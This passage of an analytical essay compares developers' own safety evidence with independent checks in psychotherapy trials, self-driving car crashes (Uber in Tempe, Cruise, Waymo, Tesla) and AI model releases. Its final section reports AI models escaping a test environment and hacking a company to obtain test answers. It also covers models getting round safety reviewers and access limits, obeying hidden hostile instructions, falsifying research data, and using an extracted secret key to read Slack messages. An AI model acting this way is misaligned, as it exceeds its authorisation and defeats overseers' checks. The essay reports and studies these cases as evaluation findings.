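Psychotherapy researchers use the term "researcher allegiance" for a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is better than others. Such researchers often trained in that therapy, and some invented it. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) examined allegiance in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* because recent meta-analyses had disagreed about how much it matters. They combined 30 meta-analyses and found a moderate and fairly robust association between allegiance and results, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research*. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would mean that allegiance accounts for about 9% of the variation in results.

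The causation could run the other way. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues set out this objection in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* Researchers may become attached to a therapy because it works, in which case even perfectly run trials would favour it. Likewise, an engineer may be optimistic about her system because she has watched it work thousands of times.

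Weak comparisons are another possible explanation. If a researcher's favourite therapy gets carefully trained therapists and its rival gets a diluted version, the favourite may really help its patients more, so the trial would be unfair even though its measurements were accurate. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* notes that researchers can't run double-blind trials of psychotherapy, and it lists ways allegiance could influence the results, including poorly trained therapists, the researcher's enthusiasm and unpublished failures. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder to see whether flaws such as non-random assignment, or therapists having different numbers of patients in the two groups, could explain the association.

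*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes this problem in trials of humanistic therapies, in which the therapist mostly listens and supports. Many of the trials it reviewed involved researchers who favoured another approach, and many used a version of humanistic therapy that wasn't a genuine attempt at treatment. Earlier research on depression had found that one such therapy was as effective as others after accounting for researchers' allegiance. The review doesn't attribute this to researchers skewing their trials on purpose, and it recommends letting supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of a trial. They would still have a stake in the result, but it would be much harder for them to test a weak version of the rival therapy.

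### Who gets to evaluate, and why harm is different

All these comparisons share a basic weakness because nobody assigns evaluators to programmes at random. Sherman and Strang point out that developers may choose sites where they know in advance that the staff are competent. Independent evaluators often arrive later, when a programme has spread to places with less money and less motivated staff. Researchers can adjust for differences that the reports record, such as pupils' ages or the size of a study, but reports seldom describe how keen a head teacher was.

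Study reports don't always make clear who counts as a developer. Wolf often had to contact researchers to find out who had paid for a study. In Canberra, Sherman told the police he was the independent evaluator, but he was also training them to run the conferences and urging them to refer cases. He and Strang doubt that anyone could have classified their role correctly from the published papers. Misclassifying studies would usually make the difference between developers' and independent evaluators' results look smaller than it is.

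The studies also provide little evidence about risk, because almost all of them measure benefits. Cochrane found only four papers that compared sponsored and independent studies on harms. The risk ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, and Cochrane rated the evidence as very low quality. An earlier version of the review, covering 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The newer result doesn't show that sponsors report harms fairly, because the interval is consistent with a large bias in either direction.

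Sponsored studies may be less reliable on harms than on benefits. A company that wants to prove its drug works needs a careful trial, because small samples and missing records tend to hide real differences. The same flaws help a company that wants to show its drug is safe. In a trial with 1,000 treated patients, a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing. Sponsored trials may therefore score well on quality partly because their sponsors needed good methods to demonstrate a benefit, and sponsors have less reason to be as thorough when looking for harms.

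## What investigators found after crashes in self-driving car tests

Crash investigators examine actual harm, which most comparisons of developers' and independent studies don't do. They can also obtain video, software logs and internal messages, so they often learn how a company reached a decision, not just what it published. But they usually examine one company, and a company that takes the same risk without crashing doesn't get a crash investigation. A crash report can show in detail how a company's stake in the results might have influenced its testing, but not how often this happens or whether a company with less at stake would have done better.

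### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

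| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
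| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Yet people at Uber knew that this danger was common. The company trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

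The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she hadn't. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

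The agency named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

The driver's lapse was so dangerous because Uber had removed or weakened most of the other safeguards. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber's software allowed, the system waited one second, without alerting the driver, in case it was a false alarm or the driver took over. If it was then too late to prevent the crash, the system sounded a warning and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

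The one-second wait probably made little difference on its own. By a rough calculation, if the system had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but Uber's modifications turned them off whenever the self-driving system was on. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However,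 Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. By December 2018, Uber had resolved these conflicts by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, who logged events on a simpler tablet. Uber told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining person more to do, including occasionally looking away from the road to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

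Uber's supervision of its drivers was also weak. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe driver. No colleague had reported her, and once she began working alone, there was nobody else in the car to notice if she used her phone.

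Uber's self-driving group had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the job of safety manager, and so was responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were safe.

No outside body checked that judgement. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside, and Uber submitted nothing to the state's transportation department. The federal regulator invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it didn't require them or evaluate the ones it received. Arizona suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but when the NTSB published its report 20 months later, the state still let other companies test in the same way.

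### Commercial pressure, inexperience and complacency

Uber's stake in its system most plausibly affected how it ran its tests. A company that wants its system ready sooner has a reason to put more cars on the road with the same staff. The NTSB does not describe a debate inside Uber about whether one person per car was enough, so we can't tell whether anyone considered the danger and judged it too leniently. Uber may not have had a procedure that required anyone to consider it. There is little sign that Uber reported selectively, since it gave investigators the data and video that exposed its failings, although refusing would have been difficult.

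Inexperience explains much of this as well. Uber had set up the group only in 2015, and few people in it knew how to manage safety. Its worry about false alarms also had a safety basis. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and needless hard braking would make such crashes more likely. After the crash, Uber dropped the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, so this doesn't show that the earlier worry was unfounded.

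The driver's lapse has a separate explanation, automation complacency. People who supervise an automated system tend to stop watching it closely, especially if it rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of this from aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial work. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures. The Tempe driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Complacency doesn't excuse streaming a television show, but it makes inattention predictable, even in a driver with no stake in the system's success.

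Researchers had documented the problem decades earlier, which also weakens Uber's case for relying on a single driver. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also moved its safety and training staff from operations to a separate department.

### The safety driver's position

Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). Twenty-four said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. One found the work exhausting by the end of the day. Few reported that their attention lapsed.

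These accounts don't fit automation complacency well, but the drivers worked under different conditions from Uber's. The Chinese drivers usually spent no more than an hour at a time at the wheel, on busy city streets, while Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving. The Tempe driver, however, had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duties. The Tempe driver gave a wrong account of what she had been doing, which is a good reason not to rely on interviews alone.

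Companies pressure drivers about when to take control. One driver's company wanted its drivers to be slower to take over, because engineers learn from a car's mistakes and can't see what the car would have done if the driver intervenes early. Another driver's manager told the team to intervene as soon as something felt wrong, to protect the car and themselves. The same car on the same road could therefore produce very different records at the two companies. In an emergency, though, drivers said they ignored company guidance, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control even if the car might be right.

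Drivers could face blame whatever they did. The company may say that a driver who takes over just before a crash helped cause it, and that a driver who doesn't take over failed to do the job. Eight drivers said their company would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and two thirds thought their company assigned blame unfairly. Chinese law held the driver responsible even for traffic violations that the system caused. One driver said the company paid some compensation for these violations but couldn't restore the points on a driver's licence.

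Drivers also have to decide what to log. After an Uber driver took over, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for potentially dangerous situations and the other for odd but harmless behaviour by the car. A driver who feared blame might have chosen the milder one, although the NTSB reports no evidence of this. None of the drivers quoted by Chu and colleagues describes being ordered to hide a takeover. But one driver, who wasn't an engineer, didn't mention suspected faults until they were certain of them for that reason. Another had reported a fault at the same intersection several times, but the company had not fixed it.

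Safety drivers don't always benefit from the system's success. One driver hoped the technology would improve enough to make the job easier, but not so much that the company would no longer need safety drivers. Such a driver might gain from finding faults, but the company's fear of accidents also gives the driver a reason to keep quiet about near misses.

### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

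On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car that had no safety driver. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. The DMV alleged that Cruise had shown it a video that did not show the dragging, and that it had learned about the dragging only from another agency. Cruise staff said they had played the full video.

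The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated on behalf of Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which had also accused Cruise of withholding information. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it didn't interview any of the regulators or examine whether Cruise's cars were safe. Shortly after the report's release, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The report's criticisms of the firm's clients are therefore more convincing than its findings in their favour.

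An engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a staff chat channel at 3:45 the next morning. Staff discussed it at a 6:00 meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Cruise's first meeting with city officials that day began at 9:05.

Six employees then prepared to meet the federal road safety regulator. The regulator had already asked by email how the car moved "following impact" and whether it could tell that someone was trapped. According to notes from the preparation, a company lawyer thought the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case the regulator asked about it. In the meeting, an engineer tried to play the full 45-second video over a poor internet connection, and he didn't mention the dragging.

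Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff took the same approach with the mayor's office and the DMV, intending to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full at three meetings. The firm couldn't determine for certain which video the DMV saw.

Cruise was less open with reporters. After senior leaders had discussed the dragging, its press staff kept saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They also showed reporters a video that left out the dragging. One employee wrote that the leaders seemed to be leaning towards sharing nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The public appears to have first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when *Forbes* reported a local politician's account.

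After the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until the cars were better at detecting people underneath them or beyond the area right next to them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that this wasn't justified given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

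That view was defensible, because this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But Cruise was also trying to expand in San Francisco, which gave its leaders a reason to prefer that conclusion. And a good overall record is little reassurance about what the software would do if another person became trapped. A safety recall followed, but that doesn't show that an independent person with the same evidence would have grounded the fleet that day.

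### Why nobody mentioned the dragging

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm also found that leaders were fixated on correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise had video proving those reports wrong. This resembles motivated reasoning, because people can easily neglect a valid accusation while defending themselves against a false one.

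Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Cruise sent the federal regulator the full video within hours of their meeting, and staff said they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport agencies the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from all officials is unlikely to have done this. The statements to reporters are harder to excuse, because senior press staff knew about the dragging while their team was still saying the car had stopped. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but that doesn't justify a false statement. Cruise's stake clearly affected what it told the public. Its silence in the meetings with regulators could have been an attempt to hide the dragging or just a very poor plan for explaining it.

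The incomplete account hurt Cruise far more than it could have helped. Cruise withdrew its cars across the United States, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 staff, according to a later Fortune article (2024). Cruise also confirmed that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, according to IoT World Today. On the morning after the crash, Cruise already faced headlines, while a suspended permit was only a possibility. This fits Moore and colleagues' argument that immediate pressures outweigh distant penalties, even though fear of those penalties should in theory make a company more open.

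Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's report, argues instead that Cruise behaved normally for a technology company, and was probably more open than most. He thinks this behaviour clashed with what people expect in industries where mistakes can kill. If he is right, Cruise's staff may have been following their industry's habits more than responding to any special pressure over this crash. To test this, researchers would need the internal messages of other companies after similar accidents, including companies that told regulators everything at the first meeting.

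## Self-driving companies' own safety figures and outside counts

The investigations in Tempe and San Francisco each began with a single crash. Companies that run self-driving cars also keep figures on all their driving, and outsiders have recalculated some of those figures.

### What counts as a disengagement

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their test miles and disengagements to the DMV every year. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company had to report a disengagement when the car detected a failure of its own technology or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

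The car can log its own failures automatically, but someone has to judge whether safety required a takeover. If engineers replay a recording and conclude that the car would have cleared a parked van by 30 centimetres, the company could decide that the takeover wasn't needed for safety and leave it out of the report.

Company policy also affects how often drivers take over, as the interviews with Chinese safety drivers showed. If a company wanted its drivers to wait and they took over four times in 10,000 miles, it would report 2,500 miles per disengagement. If another company wanted its drivers to step in early and they took over the same car ten times over the same distance, it would report 1,000.

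*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, partly because it depends on how well the drivers supervise. Fewer disengagements could mean that the car makes fewer mistakes, or that its driver has become complacent about the automation and catches fewer of them. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) adds that disengagement reports often lack the details of place and time needed for a fair comparison.

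*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies also choose their own routes and vehicles. The reports leave out simulations, private roads, other states and commercial services run under a deployment permit. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

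People still compare disengagement rates. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes liability rules proposed by Uber, highlighted a fall at Uber's robotaxi partner Nuro from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more cautious.

Companies have criticised miles per disengagement as a measure even when their own figures improved. Cruise's figure rose by 134% in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), yet Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

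California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report system failures, cars stuck in traffic lanes, total miles and, during testing, hard braking. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This definition leaves much less room for judgement, but it excludes slower city streets. A company could also improve its figures by making its cars brake less sharply, which would be dangerous if they needed to stop for a pedestrian.

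### Waymo's published record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes far more than the rules require. On its safety web page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows of this table are worked out from its published percentages and differences:

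| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

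Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted.

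The human benchmark comes from police records, which Waymo's researchers adjust in two ways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busier districts have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the second always makes Waymo look better. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

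The airbag figures depend less on analysts' choices. An airbag either inflates or it doesn't, Waymo must report it when one does, and the figure for human drivers isn't corrected for unreported crashes. The reduction is the same as for injuries, which is good evidence that the injury result doesn't depend mainly on the correction.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough.

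### A recount by insurers' researchers

The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. It uses the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, so many of these crashes were trivial. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

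Police records contain few minor crashes, so Teoh and colleagues read each company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed their disagreements. They also counted crashes that they thought a person might have reported.

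From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

This confirms Waymo's main claim, that its cars crash much less often than human drivers where they operate. The 68% figure is more favourable than the 55% in Waymo's 2024 paper, although the two studies cover different periods.

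Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, which no federal rule requires companies to report. They also relied on crash descriptions written by Waymo, nearly all of which contained redactions.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows why the companies' crash descriptions matter. Jang used only public data, covering every company that reports to NHTSA, and had an AI model classify 2,450 crashes from their descriptions. In 512 of the reports, another field named a police agency, but in 237 of these the description never mentioned the police, and the model classified the crash as one that didn't need to be reported to them. The model's classifications also tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these.

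Human readers could be misled in the same way, but probably not by enough to overturn the result. Teoh and colleagues found that 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report had involved the police. If the same share of the driverless Waymo crashes they excluded had also involved the police, adding those back would raise the total from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below human drivers' rate.

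Their finding that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often is less certain, because it is based on two crashes and on descriptions of who hit whom. But Jang found a similar pattern using the recorded points of contact. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

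The cars could still be causing some of these crashes by braking unexpectedly. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. The uncertainty interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so sudden braking doesn't seem to be making such crashes much more common than usual.

### How the benchmark changes the verdict

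The IIHS data show how much the verdict depends on which crashes one counts. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in those 50 million miles, including the trivial ones:

| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.45 | Police-reported, no freeways | 4.06 | 83% higher |
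| All 372 | 7.45 | The same, doubled to allow for unreported crashes | 8.12 | 8% lower |
| 64 that people would or might report | 1.28 | Police-reported, no freeways | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| 25 that people would clearly report | 0.50 | Police-reported, no freeways | 4.06 | 88% lower |
| 64 that people would or might report | 1.28 | Police-reported, all US roads | 3.3 | 61% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it counts the company's minor crashes but not those of human drivers. The second is closer to a fair comparison, since more than half of American crashes go unreported. But nobody knows how many minor crashes by human drivers would have met NHTSA's very low threshold. The fourth favors Waymo too much because it drops the company's uncertain cases and keeps every crash in the police records.

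The last row includes rural roads as well as freeways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of freeways. Freeways accounted for 22% of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS data. If they also accounted for 40% of the miles, including them would lower the human rate from 4.06 to about 3.1 and shrink Waymo's advantage from 68% to 59%. That comparison would also be unfair to Waymo, because its cars were driving only on the more dangerous streets.

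A subtler mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so the national figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles is equivalent to 1.9 crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's 1.28 with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make it look only 33% safer.

In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. The figures for Austin are even further apart, but IIHS counted only two Waymo crashes there.

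The areas the two benchmarks cover probably matter more for injuries. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is less than 1.5 times the IIHS figure, about what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. The IIHS's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's researchers weighted their benchmark towards the streets Waymo's cars use most.

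Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver on the same streets, but it depends on the company's own model. Against the institute's benchmark, Waymo's latest San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 per million miles would be a 47% reduction instead of 90%. Across all its cities, the reduction would be about 55% instead of 82%. These figures are rough because the periods and cities don't match exactly, but Waymo still has a much lower injury rate than human drivers.

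### How independent the outside checks are

IIHS paid for its own study, and insurers have little reason to make a dangerous car look safe. But Waymo lists IIHS as a research partner, and Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for studies of this kind alongside several researchers who worked on Waymo's crash papers.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo more directly. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles, and three of its six authors had also written Waymo's 2024 crash paper. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's involvement weakens the studies as outside checks, but other people file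 the claims, so Waymo can't choose which ones are filed.

Waymo also cites an outside audit of its remote assistance, in which staff advise a car in ambiguous situations. The auditor checked whether the programme followed industry practice, so the audit doesn't test the crash figures.

Critics also object that Waymo's cars often have nobody inside to be hurt, which does give Waymo an advantage in any count of injuries. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between self-driving and human crashes in how often someone is injured. It can't explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much.

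The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% of the distance that Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today. That matters little for common crashes, since the 64 crashes in the IIHS study are enough to show a large difference, but it matters much more for deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, average drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so they would have about a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

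### Tesla and the missing miles

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). A Tesla employee sat in the front seat of each car as a safety monitor and could intervene if the car made a mistake. A crash rate with monitors aboard measures the car and the monitor together, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's driverless record. To make that comparison, outsiders would also need to know how often the monitors stepped in.

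Tesla, like Waymo, must report its crashes to NHTSA. In its early robotaxi reports, it withheld the descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders could see that a crash had happened but not how. At least some later descriptions are public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* covers a September 2026 report from Dallas, classified as a collision with a fixed object, with a minor injury and hospitalisation. According to the description, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers alleged that they had sought medical care. Withholding a description can therefore make a crash look worse than it was, as well as hide a company's mistakes.

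*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab in eight crashes in about two months of service by November 2026. The crash rate depends on mileage. It would be eight per million miles if the cars had driven a million miles, and 80 if they had driven 100,000. Even with the mileage, comparing this rate with Waymo's older rate of 7.45 would be unfair to Tesla, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial crashes in June 2025.

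Tesla says that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software that private owners use while watching the road, has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, disputes this and argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven for both this software and Tesla's robotaxis. It counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier.

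A worsening crash rate could still be lower than the human one, so the worsening alone doesn't justify the newsletter's title. Tesla's claim is also hard to assess, because the owner may prevent many of the crashes the software's mistakes would otherwise cause. Highways made up 58% of the software's miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, so a fair human benchmark would need about the same mix of roads.

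NHTSA's rules make it much harder for a self-driving company to hide crashes than for a drug company to leave a failed trial unpublished, and they are a large part of why outsiders could check Waymo's record. But companies can choose whether to publish their mileage, and those with good records have more reason to do so. Waymo's confirmed figures are therefore little evidence of how safe its competitors are.

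Cruise may be an example. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars but had no usable mileage to compare them with. If about five million of Cruise's miles were driverless, the rate would be roughly eight crashes per million miles, twice the human rate across the areas IIHS studied. The right benchmark is especially uncertain in San Francisco, where most of these crashes happened, but this estimate makes the overall record that Cruise's leaders relied on after the October 2023 crash look much less reassuring.

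California's new rules require every company with a testing or deployment permit to report its mileage, which should make the same calculation possible for all of them in that state. The rules don't cover Tesla's cars in Austin or Dallas.

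## AI companies' own safety evaluations set beside outside ones

Outsiders could count Waymo's crashes themselves because American companies must report such crashes to a regulator. They have much less information for checking an AI company's safety tests. Most of it comes from the system card, a report that the developer publishes when it releases a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate.

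### One release, from choosing the tests to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably did what people wanted and stayed within what they had authorised.

OpenAI chose most of the tests and ran them itself. It designed one of its new tests after an incident it disclosed in July, in which some of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. The new test placed a tempting target near a very hard hacking task to see whether the model would attack the target.

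Three outside organisations also tested the model. Gray Swan, which makes automated red-teaming tools, checked whether hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page could hijack it. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

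| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm in realistic office tasks, with default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Obeyed hidden hostile instructions at least once in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
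| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacked outside software projects in a simulated hacking test | AISI | not given | 12% |

OpenAI also interpreted the ambiguous results. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Sol and Astra each redo the last step, and used another AI model to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misbehaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

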